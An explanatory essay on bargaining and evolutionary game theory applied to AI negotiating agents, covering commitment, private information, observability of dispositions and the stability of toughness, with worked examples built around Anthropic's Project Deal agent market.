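# Commitment and signalling in AI bargaining when preferences are partly visible

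## Bargaining, commitment and what one side can see of the other

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement settle how much each of them gains. Economists and political scientists developed the theory mostly with people, firms and governments in mind. The two concepts that matter most here are commitment, which is anything that binds a bargainer's later choices, and signal, which is anything from which the other side can learn about the bargainer. Both work differently once one side can see part of what the other wants. AI agents that negotiate for an owner are often in that position, because their makers publish descriptions of how they should behave and a rival may have access to the same model. Researchers have tested only parts of the theory on these agents.

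### A sale between two agents

In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic ran a week-long classified market among staff in its San Francisco office, with copies of its model Claude negotiating for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human intervention.

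An agent buying for an employee named Rowan announced that it had "up to $100" for a bicycle. Celine's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike at around $75. Rowan's agent proposed $55, Celine's proposed $65, and Rowan's accepted.

Suppose the bike was worth the full $100 to Rowan, and that Celine would rather keep it than sell for less than $30 (an invented figure). The *surplus*, the total gain that a deal makes possible, is then $70. At a price of $65, each side gains $35. In a parallel run of the same market, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented Celine, and the bike went to the same buyer for $38. On the same assumptions, Celine gains $8 and Rowan gains $62. These gains are *material payoffs*, meaning what an agent or its owner actually gains, whatever the agent's instructions or training may lead it to pursue. Their *disagreement outcome*, which is what happens if the talks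 fail, is that Celine keeps the bike and Rowan keeps the money.

Suppose each agent names one final price. If Celine's agent will insist on $65, the *best response* of Rowan's agent, the choice that gains it most given what the other does, is to pay $65, since a surplus of $35 is better than none. If Rowan's agent will pay $65 and no more, the best response of Celine's agent is to ask for exactly that. Two choices that are best responses to each other form a *Nash equilibrium*. The same reasoning holds at every other price between $30 and $100, so the equilibrium condition rules out very little. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes such a range as having "no resting place", because at any price inside it, at least one side would have conceded more, and the other side knows it.

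In practice the sides seldom know the range. Celine's minimum was *private information*, something one party knows and the other does not. Rowan's maximum was also private until the agent posted it. Celine's agent did not then demand $100, and we cannot tell from a single sale how much the disclosure cost Rowan, if anything.

### Gaining by giving up the freedom to yield

In Schelling's account, bargainers concede when they come to think that the other side will not, so a bargainer can win by becoming unable to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to them, so the seller can see that the buyer will refuse it. A seller who prefers $16,000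 to no sale has to take $16,000, and the buyer gains $4,000.

The bet works only if the seller can see and understand it. Otherwise, in Schelling's view, the buyer has given up flexibility needlessly. The bet can also fail if the seller has already made a binding promise to accept no less than $19,000. If the two negotiate by letter, each may sign a commitment before the other's arrives, leaving them with incompatible positions and no sale. Or the seller may find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the buyer released.

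Schelling also noted that a delegate can serve the same purpose as the bet. An agent cannot offer more than $16,000 if its board has authorised no more than that and cannot meet again for months. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, connect this to software that bargains for people, and add that an owner can in principle choose an AI agent's preferences far more freely than those of a human delegate. Anthropic's market met only half of Schelling's condition. The agents could not go back to their owners for new instructions, but each agent's instructions were in its own prompt, where the counterpart could not read them, so any limit they set did not constrain the counterpart.

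A negotiator's character can make a commitment credible without a contract. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who truly is. He imagined a population in which only some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who belongs, the members have the advantage because only they can make a credible final offer.

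### Why deals fail between careful bargainers

Failure to agree wastes the surplus, so it seems two competent bargainers should always find some deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) examined why states sometimes fight instead. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any whole-dollar split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. More generally, let the prize be 1, let *p* be the probability that side A wins a fight, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting. If neither minds risk, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. That range is as wide as the combined cost of fighting, so if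 fighting costs anything, some settlement is better for both.

Fearon found three explanations of conflict that survive this argument:

- **Private information, with an incentive to misrepresent it.** If both sides are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split of $100 satisfies them. Fully rational parties with the same information should not disagree like that, so at least one must know something the other does not. Talking does not clear it up, because a weak party gains by passing for a strong one.
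- **Commitment problems.** A settlement that both prefer today collapses if one side will have reason to break it tomorrow. A rising state cannot bind itself never to exploit its future strength, and a declining one may attack while it still can.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Two princes cannot both sit on one throne. Fearon thought this the least convincing of the three, since the parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots.

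Schelling's buyer gains because he can commit to refusing a higher price, while Fearon's states suffer because they cannot commit to keeping a promise.

Private information alone is enough to prevent some trades that would benefit both buyer and seller. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered one seller, one buyer and one object, where each person knows only their own valuation. They proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that the object is sold when the buyer values it more than the seller does and kept otherwise, if both sides act in their own interest and take part voluntarily, and no outsider pays a subsidy. The proof assumes that the two valuations are independent and that each can fall anywhere within an interval that overlaps the other's.

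Worthwhile trades can fail because each side does better by misstating what the object is worth to it. Suppose each side's valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100. Both name a price at the same moment, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In an equilibrium of this game that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, the seller asks for two thirds of the true valuation plus $25, and the buyer bids two thirds of the true valuation plus about $8.33. A seller who values the object at $40 therefore asks for $51.67, while a buyer who values it at $60 bids $48.33, so they don't trade and a surplus of $20 is lost. Under these strategies a sale happens only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least $25, which rules out 44% of the worthwhile trades and loses about 16% of the total gain. No other procedure does better on average. A subsidy could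 prevent the loss, but it would have to be at least as large as the entire expected gain from trading.

The theorem does not apply to every set of possible valuations. If the seller's valuation can only be $1 or $4 and the buyer's only $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale. But the impossibility returns if even a little probability is spread over the values in between.

Bargaining can fail even when both sides are intelligent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a bargainer who is unsure about the other side must weigh a better price against a higher risk of refusal. They argue that because the failures come from incentives, more capable agents may not avoid them by default. Changing what each side can see could change the outcome.

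### What a counterpart can see of an AI agent

Some of an AI agent's preferences are publicly documented. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Anthropic has a comparable document for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Ao and Wu observe in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) that both documents combine fixed rules with behaviour that customers may adjust. A counterpart can look up the fixed rules but cannot see an owner's adjustments, such as a price limit or an instruction to bargain hard. The documents also describe intended behaviour, which training may not produce. Hadfield and Koh stress that current methods leave a model's goals opaque, so even its makers cannot be sure what it is optimising.

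Agents can also introduce themselves through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard for communication between agents from different makers, in which each agent supplies an "agent card". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's data fields, defines the card as a self-describing manifest with the agent's identity, capabilities and skills. The weak point is that agents describe themselves, and a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation compares the examples in the skills field to product copy. Privacy is also part of the design, since Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among the protocol's purposes letting agents work together without access to each other's internal state. Ao and Wu note that a card does not yet certify any limit on an agent's behaviour. It can, however, identify the provider and version, which a counterpart may then match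 with a published specification.

An agent without a card may still be identifiable as a particular model from its writing style. Ao and Wu cite work by McGovern and colleagues (2025) and Lu and colleagues (2026) that found persistent stylistic fingerprints in the output of different AI systems, though identification from them is imperfect. Even a certain identification would establish only which model the agent uses. Rowan's agent bargained in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy because Rowan had asked for it, and neither the voice nor the model showed the most Rowan would pay.

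Past behaviour is better evidence of what an agent will accept, if others can see it. Schelling argued that negotiators can stake their reputation only if both the opening offer and the final outcome become known, which doesn't happen in private negotiations. With AI, it is also unclear whose reputation is at stake, because the same model may bargain gently for one owner and harshly for the next, and a new version may not behave like the old one.

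Access to the same model is the channel with the least precedent among human negotiators. In two of Anthropic's four runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. A bargainer in such a market could in principle run a private copy of its opponent and test which offers it accepts. The copy would have the model's general tendencies but lack the owner's instructions, and it might not answer the same way twice because models usually generate text with some randomness. Letting the other side read the actual program is a stronger form of access, and it has its own theory.

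### Dispositions, observability and selection

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, model the payoff that a player tries to maximise as the material payoff plus an extra term, which they call a *disposition*. An agent for which the term is zero pursues only its material payoff. Celine's agent would have a disposition of toughness if it counted any sale below $60 as carrying an additional loss of $40. An offer of $50 might leave Celine $20 better off, but the agent would score it at minus $20 and walk away. Overconfidence is also a disposition, since it too makes what an agent pursues differ from what it really gains.

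*Observability*, written *q*, is the probability that a counterpart sees an agent's disposition before acting. Models differ in how they treat values between 0 and 1. In one version of the model by Heifetz and colleagues, preferences are fully visible in some fraction of encounters and hidden in the rest. In Ao and Wu's model, whether one side sees the other's choice of AI is independent of whether the other sees its own, so neither knows if its choice has been seen. The channels above do not fit either version exactly, because a counterpart may recognise the AI model and still know nothing of its instructions.

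A disposition that others can see may benefit its holder, because they adjust to it. To study whether such a disposition then becomes common in a population, economists usually use the *indirect evolutionary approach*, in which agents act on their own preferences and material payoffs determine which preferences multiply. For AI agents, preferences can multiply simply because owners copy the dispositions that earned well and drop those that did not. *Payoff-monotonic selection* is any such process in which dispositions with a higher average material payoff grow faster than those with a lower one.

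In a simple model, agents meet in random pairs to divide $10. Two flexible agents take $5 each. A tough agent gets $7 from a flexible one, which recognises that its opponent is tough and settles for $3. Two tough agents reach no deal and get nothing. If a share *x* of the population is tough, a tough agent earns 7(1 − *x*) on average and a flexible one earns 5 − 2*x*. At *x* = 10% that is $6.30 against $4.80, so the tough share grows. Under a common rule, which multiplies each type's share by its payoff relative to the population average, it rises from 10% to about 13%, then 16%, then 19%. Growth stops at 40%, where both types earn $4.20. If the population starts at 80% tough, tough agents earn $1.40 and flexible ones $3.40, so the tough share falls towards 40%.

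A population is *evolutionarily stable* if a rare newcomer with another disposition does no better than the incumbents and so cannot spread. An all-flexible population is not stable, because a lone tough agent would earn $7 among agents earning $5. An all-tough population is not stable either, because a lone flexible agent would earn $3 among agents earning nothing. The mixture with 40% tough agents is stable. If the tough share rises to 45%, tough agents earn $3.85 and flexible ones earn $4.10, so the tough share falls again. Heifetz and colleagues caution that stability is a static property. It means that a population can resist small intrusions, but does not show whether selection would bring a different population to that state. In this example selection does so from any starting mixture of the two types, and the agents end up with $4.20 each, compared with $5 each in an all-flexible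 population.

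## Why a visible disposition can pay

In the $10 example, we assumed that flexible agents yield to tough ones. Economists derive this behavior from what both sides want and what each can see of the other. The simplest case is full observability (*q* = 1).

### Scoring preferences by what they earn

Early evolutionary game theory treated each individual as programmed to play one strategy, and selection acted on the strategies. Güth and Yaari (1992) let selection act on preferences instead. In their example, two players know each other's preferences, and a preference for reciprocity is evolutionarily stable. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, trace the name for this method, the "indirect evolutionary approach", to Güth and Kliemt (1998).

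The first step of the approach is to find the Nash equilibrium for two agents with given preferences. The second is to calculate what each agent earns in material terms from the equilibrium actions, and credit that payoff to its preferences. Heifetz and colleagues call the second step a "types game" because it works as if each side had chosen a disposition and received the resulting material payoff.

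*Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) gives an example with two people fishing in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first earns (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². The more the other person fishes, the less each unit of effort brings in. If both care only about their own material payoff, each chooses an effort of 4 and earns 16.

If one of them is instead spiteful, and maximises their own payoff minus half of the other's, that person fishes harder, at 4.52. The other knows this and cuts back to 3.87, because fishing has become less rewarding. The spiteful one now earns 16.02, slightly more than before, despite not trying to maximise their earnings, and the other earns 14.98. If both are spiteful, each earns only 14.81, but a rare spiteful newcomer almost never meets another, so spite spreads at first.

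### A small bias costs almost nothing

Spite changed the spiteful person's earnings in two ways. The extra effort alone would have lowered those earnings by 0.27 if the other person had stayed at 4. This is the *direct effect* of the disposition, which comes from the agent's own change of action. The other person's retreat raised the spiteful person's earnings by 0.29, which is the *indirect effect*. The net gain was 0.02.

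Milder spite does better. Someone who subtracts only a tenth of the other's payoff fishes with an effort of 4.11, loses 0.01 directly and gains 0.05 indirectly, for a total payoff of 16.04. As spite weakens, the direct loss shrinks much faster than the indirect gain, because a small departure from the best possible effort barely lowers the spiteful person's payoff.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, turned this into a general argument. Let Π be an agent's material payoff, *x* its own action, *y* the counterpart's action and *τ* the degree of its bias, with *τ* = 0 for an agent that pursues only its material payoff. As the bias grows from zero, the equilibrium payoff changes at the rate

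Π<sub>x</sub> · (d*x*/d*τ*) + Π<sub>y</sub> · (d*y*/d*τ*)

Here Π<sub>x</sub> is the change in the agent's payoff for a small increase in its own action, and Π<sub>y</sub> is the same for the counterpart's action. An unbiased agent has already chosen the *x* that maximises its payoff, so Π<sub>x</sub> and the direct effect are zero there. The indirect effect usually isn't zero, because the counterpart chose *y* to suit itself, and the agent would gain if *y* moved one way and lose if it moved the other. A small bias in the right direction therefore gains the agent more from the change in *y* than it loses from the change in *x*.

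### Which way the bias should point

In the fishing example, spite paid and a little generosity would have lost money. In other games it is the reverse. Heifetz and colleagues give a condition for symmetric games, where both sides face the same choices and payoffs. The favoured degree of bias has the same sign as the product of three quantities:

- **Π<sub>y</sub>, the effect of the counterpart's action on the agent.** It is positive if the agent gains when the counterpart does more.
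- **Π<sub>xy</sub>, the link between the two actions.** It is positive if more effort by one side makes effort more worthwhile for the other, so that the counterpart answers an increase with an increase. Economists then call the actions *strategic complements*. If it is negative they are *strategic substitutes*, and the counterpart answers an increase by cutting back.
- **B<sub>xτ</sub>, the push that the bias gives to the agent's own action.** It is positive if a higher *τ* makes the agent do more.

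At the lake, each person's fishing harms the other, and each cuts back when the other fishes harder. Both effects are negative, so their product is positive, and the condition favours any bias that makes a person fish more, such as spite or overconfidence about the catch.

Suppose instead that the two work on a joint project, and each earns (10 + *y*/2)*x* − *x*². Each now gains from the other's effort and works harder when the other does. A bias towards more effort again benefits whoever has it, but here altruism produces that bias, because extra effort helps the partner. Alger's formula for the evolutionarily stable weight on the other's payoff gives −0.2 at the lake and about +0.33 for the project.

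Altruism and spite follow a simpler rule, which Alger and Weibull report from their earlier work. Complements favour altruism and substitutes favour spite. Altruism raises an agent's effort only where effort helps the other side, and in a symmetric game this is also where the other side's effort helps the agent. The two effects therefore always have the same sign, so their product is positive and the result depends only on whether the actions are complements or substitutes.

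The result also depends on which dispositions the modeller allows. Bester and Güth (1998) allowed altruism and self-interest but not spite, and so they found self-interest to be stable when actions are substitutes. Bolle (2000) and Possajennikov (2000) also allowed spite, a negative weight on the other player's payoff, and found that spite was stable instead.

### Almost every game, and the exceptions

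The main theorem in *What to maximize if you must* is that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some degree of the bias raises an agent's material payoff against an unbiased counterpart. Payoff-monotonic selection therefore cannot lead to a population in which every agent pursues only its material payoff. Heifetz and colleagues also use the theorem to show that, in almost every game, an owner can gain by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from the owner's. This applies in principle to an AI negotiator, but the proof assumes idealised players who always reach equilibrium.

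Here, "almost every" is a technical term meaning that a small random change in the payoffs would almost surely turn an exception into an ordinary case. Exceptions can still be common in practice. A shopper facing a fixed price list is one such case, because the price does not depend on the shopper's disposition, and being tough only makes the shopper miss some good purchases.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee a large gain. In the lake example, even the best degree of spite against an unbiased person raises earnings only from 16 to about 16.07. Nor does the theorem imply that every bias of a given kind helps. If a little altruism raises earnings, a little spite normally lowers them.

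Besides full observability, the proof requires actions that vary continuously, like a price or a level of effort, and payoffs that change smoothly with those actions. The equilibrium must also not lie at the edge of what the agents can do, because an agent that already does as much as it can may not change its action at all when it acquires a small bias.

A visible disposition can still benefit an agent when there are only a few options, though the argument is different. Alger and Weibull use a game in which each of two agents is either aggressive or accommodating. If both are aggressive, each loses 1. If only one is, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both accommodate, each gets 2. Two agents that pursue only their material payoff each choose aggression at random two thirds of the time, and average about 0.67. If one agent is instead visibly bound to be aggressive, such an opponent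 does better to accommodate and get nothing than to fight and lose 1, so the aggressive agent gets 4. This bias is as large as it can be, yet it does not directly lower the agent's payoff, because constant aggression would also average 0.67 against an opponent that kept choosing at random as before.

The most important assumption for bargaining is about the number of equilibria. The theorem requires each equilibrium to be isolated, with no others arbitrarily close to it, and the sign condition requires that there be only one for each pair of dispositions. Otherwise, a small bias might move the agents to a different equilibrium, and whether it helped would depend on which one they reached. The bicycle sale in Anthropic's market doesn't meet either requirement if each agent names one final price, because every price between Celine's minimum and Rowan's maximum is then an equilibrium. The theory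 can be used to predict the effect of toughness there only if something else determines the price.

### A buyer that undervalues the goods

One way to set a price is to let the seller post it. The following illustration does not come from the literature. An item costs the seller nothing and is worth *v* to the buyer, where *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the buyer's side knows *v*. The buyer's agent is tough to degree *e*, meaning it acts as if the item were worth *v* − *e*. The seller sees *e* and names one price, which the agent accepts or refuses.

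At a price *p*, the agent buys if *v* is at least *p* + *e*, which has a probability of 1 − *e* − *p*. The seller therefore expects to earn *p*(1 − *e* − *p*) and does best with a price of (1 − *e*)/2. A sale then requires *v* to be at least (1 + *e*)/2, so its probability is also (1 − *e*)/2. The average value of the item when the agent buys is (3 + *e*)/4. Subtracting the price leaves an average gain of (1 + 3*e*)/4 per purchase, and multiplying by the chance of a sale gives the buyer's true expected payoff:

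(1 − *e*)(1 + 3*e*)/8

| Toughness *e* | Price | Chance of sale | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 45% | 0.146 | 0.203 | 0.349 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.278 |
| 2/3 | 0.17 | 17% | 0.125 | 0.028 | 0.153 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.046 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

If the price stayed at 0.50, an agent with a toughness of 0.1 would miss the purchases in which the item is worth between 0.50 and 0.60. These are the least profitable purchases, so the direct loss to the buyer is only 0.005. The indirect gain, from the price cut to 0.45, is about 0.026. Doubling the toughness to 0.2 quadruples the direct loss to 0.020 but only about doubles the indirect gain, to 0.055.

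Moderate toughness is therefore best for the buyer, whose payoff peaks at *e* = 1/3. At *e* = 2/3 the buyer does only as well as with an unbiased agent, and with anything tougher they do worse. The seller still cuts the price for a very tough buyer, but too few sales go through for the buyer to benefit.

Even the best degree of toughness, *e* = 1/3, makes the agent turn down some purchases that would have left its owner better off. It refuses the posted price of 0.33 whenever the item is worth between 0.33 and 0.67, which happens in a third of all cases. The buyer still gains 0.042 overall, but the seller loses 0.139, more than three times as much.

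### When both sides are tough

Sellers can be tough as well. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, modelled a population of people who vary in toughness, meet at random to bargain, and can see how tough the other is. They identified a class of bargaining mechanisms, or rules that determine from both sides' behaviour whether a sale happens, under which moderate toughness takes over the population.

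*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) quantifies this for the sealed-bid procedure that Myerson and Satterthwaite discussed, in which both sides name a price at the same time. Valuations again run from $0 to $100. A tough seller bargains as if the item were worth a fixed amount more to them than it is, and a tough buyer as if it were worth a fixed amount less. Each sees the other's toughness but not the other's valuation. The model assumes that both then play the usual equilibrium, scaled down to the narrower range in which a deal still looks worthwhile to both.

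If neither side is tough, each expects to gain $7.03. If only the seller is tough, by $10, the paper's formulas give the seller $7.40 and the buyer $5.13. The buyer then does better to be tough too, and if both are tough by $10, each expects $5.40. This outcome is the only equilibrium of the types game. The chance of a sale falls from 28% to 18%, and both sides are worse off than if neither had been tough, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

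Toughness is profitable only under some bargaining rules. A tough seller gets a better price in the deals that still go through but loses some deals. In this model, a little toughness is worthwhile if the side's average gain from a completed deal is less than a third of the range of valuations, or about $33 here. If the rules let only very profitable deals through, each lost deal sacrifices too much profit. The average gain in the sealed-bid procedure is $25, which meets the condition. Heifetz, Segev and Talley report that virtually all the specific bargaining equilibria they found in the literature keep the two sides' combined average gain below two thirds of the range, as the condition requires.

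Making deals more valuable makes both sides tougher, because toughness earns more when the surplus is larger. Suppose an outsider pays each side a bonus for every completed sale and recovers the expected cost through an upfront tax on both. Without toughness, the best bonus would be about $16.67 for each side. With toughness, the best bonus doubles to $33.33, and each side's toughness rises from $10 to $16.67. The total gain after tax is $16.67 in both cases, so in this model a large enough bonus can make up for the extra toughness.

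The same trade-off appears in political science models of conflict. In *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017), evolution shapes how much each party likes or dislikes fighting. "Irrational" toughness brings better bargains but also more wasteful conflict.

Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, found that tough behaviour survives in a two-stage game in which both sides make demands, and that almost the entire surplus may be lost. Poulsen also studied the ultimatum game, where one side, like the seller in the posted-price example, makes a single offer that the other can only accept or refuse. Selection eliminates toughness in that game unless the side making the offer directly observes the other's commitment to refuse low offers.

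## How the advantage depends on the chance of being seen

A toughness of 1/3 was best for the buyer in the posted-price example because the seller always saw it. Now suppose the seller sees a buyer's toughness *e* only with probability *q*. Otherwise, the seller knows only the average toughness of buyers and sets the price that is best against the average buyer.

### A seller who sees toughness only some of the time

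A single buyer's hidden toughness has no effect on the price *p*. It only makes the agent refuse items worth between *p* and *p* + *e*. These come up with probability *e* and would have gained the buyer *e*/2 on average, so hidden toughness costs *e*²/2 whatever the price. When the seller does see *e*, the buyer earns (1 − *e*)(1 + 3*e*)/8 as before, which is the same as 1/8 + *e*/4 − 3*e*²/8. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities, the part of the buyer's payoff that depends on *e* is

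*q*(*e*/4 − 3*e*²/8) − (1 − *q*)*e*²/2 = *qe*/4 − (4 − *q*)*e*²/8

This is largest where its slope is zero, at

*e* = *q*/(4 − *q*)

The toughness of the other buyers does not appear in the formula. It changes the price that a hidden buyer pays, but not which toughness is best. A population in which every buyer has the best toughness is therefore evolutionarily stable, and from other starting points selection favours the buyers closest to that toughness.

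| Chance of being seen *q* | Stable toughness *e* | Price | Chance of sale | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.49 | 49% | 0.131 | 0.237 | 0.369 |
| 0.5 | 1/7 | 0.43 | 43% | 0.153 | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 33% | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.278 |

At *q* = 0.5, an unbiased newcomer earns 0.144 on average, less than the 0.153 that the tough buyers earn. When the seller cannot see the newcomer, the newcomer benefits from the others' toughness. It pays the same 0.43 as they do and makes every worthwhile purchase, which earns it 0.163. When the seller does see the newcomer, the price rises to 0.50 and the newcomer earns 0.125.

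Some toughness is profitable whenever *q*, the chance of being seen, is above zero, because a small enough bias loses almost nothing. An all-or-nothing disposition is profitable only if *q* is high enough. Suppose a proposer usually offers $1 out of $10, and a rare responder refuses anything below $4. If the proposer sees this disposition, it offers $4. Otherwise it offers $1, and the responder refuses and gets nothing. The responder averages 4*q* dollars, compared with $1 for one who accepts everything, so its disposition is profitable only if *q* is above 25%.

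This helps explain why unseen toughness dies out in Poulsen's ultimatum game. A proposer who cannot foresee a refusal does not improve the offer to avoid it.

Toughness can survive without being seen when both sides make demands, as in Poulsen's two-stage game. In a simpler one-stage version, two agents who can't see each other's dispositions each demand a share of $10. They get what they demanded if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. Suppose 4/7 of the population demands $7 and 3/7 demands $3. An agent that demands $3 always gets it. An agent that demands $7 gets it only when the other demands $3, which happens three times in seven, so it also averages $3. A newcomer that demands $5 would average only $2.14. The mixture is therefore stable, even though it wastes 40% of the surplus on average.

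How much such populations waste can depend on small details. Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, showed that under some tie-breaking rules, all the surplus is lost as the number of possible demands grows without limit. Population size also matters. Konrad and Morath (2016), in *Bargaining with incomplete information*, studied take-it-or-leave-it offers in finite populations and found that responders reject some offers that are better than their disagreement outcome.

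### When any preference can arise

Toughness is only one kind of disposition, and *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) allows every possible preference over the outcomes of a game. Agents from one large population meet in random pairs. Each agent sees the other's preferences with probability *q*, independently of whether the other agent sees its preferences, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is. A population is stable if, after a few newcomers with any preferences arrive, no incumbent earns less than the newcomers and behaviour stays almost the same.

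The prisoner's dilemma shows how the answer changes with *q*. Two players who cooperate earn 2 each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other 0.

When players always see each other's preferences, a population of defectors is not stable. A few newcomers who are indifferent between all outcomes can invade it, because any action is a best response for them. They can defect against the incumbents and cooperate with one another. They earn 1 against incumbents, as everyone does, but 2 among themselves, so they spread. Economists call this a "secret handshake", after an argument by Robson (1990). It works against any population whose members would all earn more if they all played something else, so only efficient outcomes can be stable.

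An outcome can then be stable even though one side could gain by breaking it. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, give an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins's game about parental care. A faithful male and a "fast" female (one who does not insist on a long courtship) earn 5 each, but a male who deserts such a female earns 15 and leaves her with −5. The faithful outcome can be stable if females are fast only with males certain to be faithful. A male whose preferences visibly allow for desertion then meets a "coy" female, who insists on a long courtship, and he earns nothing by deserting.

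When preferences cannot be observed, neither the handshake nor the conditional trust can work. If behaviour is not a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, some other action earns more. A rare newcomer can take that action without provoking a response, because nobody knows the newcomer is different. Stable behaviour must therefore be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection.

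This result has exceptions. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, list several ways other preferences can survive even when they are unseen. For example, agents' tendency to meet others of their own kind favours altruism, and a small population favours spite.

Between the two extremes, the handshake works some of the time. Suppose newcomers cooperate only when they see that the other is a newcomer. When two of them meet, both see this with probability *q*² and earn 2 each. With probability 2*q*(1 − *q*) only one sees it, and they earn 0 and 3, or 1.5 on average. Otherwise both defect and earn 1 each. The average is 2*q*² + 3*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)², or 1 + *q*, so the newcomers do better than the defectors whenever *q* is above zero.

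A small chance of being seen, *q*, may leave no stable outcome in which everyone takes a definite action. Tu and Juang prove that when *q* is close to zero, any such outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and the handshake destabilizes it. In practice, the pressure against mutual defection can be very weak. If *q* is 1% and newcomers make up 1% of the population, their advantage is 0.0001 per encounter, which random variation could easily outweigh.

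The efficiency result seems to conflict with the posted-price example, where full observability gave the lowest total payoff in the table. The two differ in which dispositions can arise. The tough population in the example is stable only if nothing but the buyers' degree of toughness can vary. Suppose instead that newcomers appeared among both buyers and sellers and recognised one another. If they traded with each other at a price of 0.40 without any toughness, and treated everyone else as the incumbents do, a buyer would expect 0.18 from these trades instead of 0.167, and a seller 0.24 instead of 0.111, so the newcomers would spread.

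The result also assumes that agents care only about outcomes. Herold and Kuzmics let preferences depend on the opponent's type as well, and they subtitled an earlier version of their paper "Almost anything is stable".

### Buyers and sellers as separate populations

Dekel and colleagues drew both players from one population. Tu and Juang extended the model to players with fixed roles, such as buyers and sellers, with a separately evolving population for each role. A group of newcomers fails if its members in any one population earn less than the incumbents there, because its members in the other populations then lose the partners they depended on. The results for the prisoner's dilemma carry over, so a small chance of seeing the other player's preferences can destabilize even a *strict* equilibrium, in which anyone who deviates alone is worse off.

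But a bad outcome can also be stable when preferences are slightly less than fully observable. In one of Tu and Juang's examples, two players each choose between a first and a second option. If both choose the first, they earn 5 each. If both choose the second, the row player still earns 5 but the column player earns 10. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both choosing the second is better for the column player and no worse for the row player, so a population that uses the first is not stable when preferences are fully observable.

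At any *q* below 1 it can be. Suppose newcomers on both sides switch to the second option when they recognise each other. At *q* = 0.99, one of them fails to recognise the other in about 2% of their meetings, and then both get nothing. The row newcomers therefore average about 4.90 across all their meetings with column newcomers, instead of 5, with no offsetting gain, so they die out. Near-perfect observability guarantees only that no alternative would leave *everyone* strictly better off.

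For two-player games, Tu and Juang also prove that a strict equilibrium is stable at every *q* if no alternative makes one side better off without hurting the other. When two sides divide a surplus by each making one demand, every exact split that gives both something meets this condition. This kind of stability therefore does not determine who gets the larger share. A population in which sellers always ask $65 for the bicycle and buyers always pay it could be stable, and so could one that trades at $38.

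With three or more players, the condition is not enough, because different groups of newcomers can deviate together. Tu and Juang then require that no subgroup could change its actions without reducing its members' combined payoff.

### A rare clear view and a constant blurred one

In all these models, an agent sees the other's disposition either exactly or not at all. The effects are very different if it instead gets an unreliable reading every time. An authenticated record of an AI agent's model and version that only some counterparts check is closer to the first case, and a guess from the agent's writing style is closer to the second.

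*A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) compares the effects of how often a signal about preferences arrives and how much it reveals. A signal that fully reveals preferences can destabilize a strict equilibrium even if it rarely arrives. If the signal is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium is stable, however often the signal arrives.

Errors are so damaging because newcomers are rare. Suppose that 1% of agents are newcomers, and that readings of whether an agent is a newcomer are correct 90% of the time. Only about 8% of the agents that appear to be newcomers really are. In the prisoner's dilemma, newcomers who cooperate with every agent that appears to be a newcomer lose about 0.099 per encounter by cooperating with defectors, and gain only about 0.009 by cooperating with one another.

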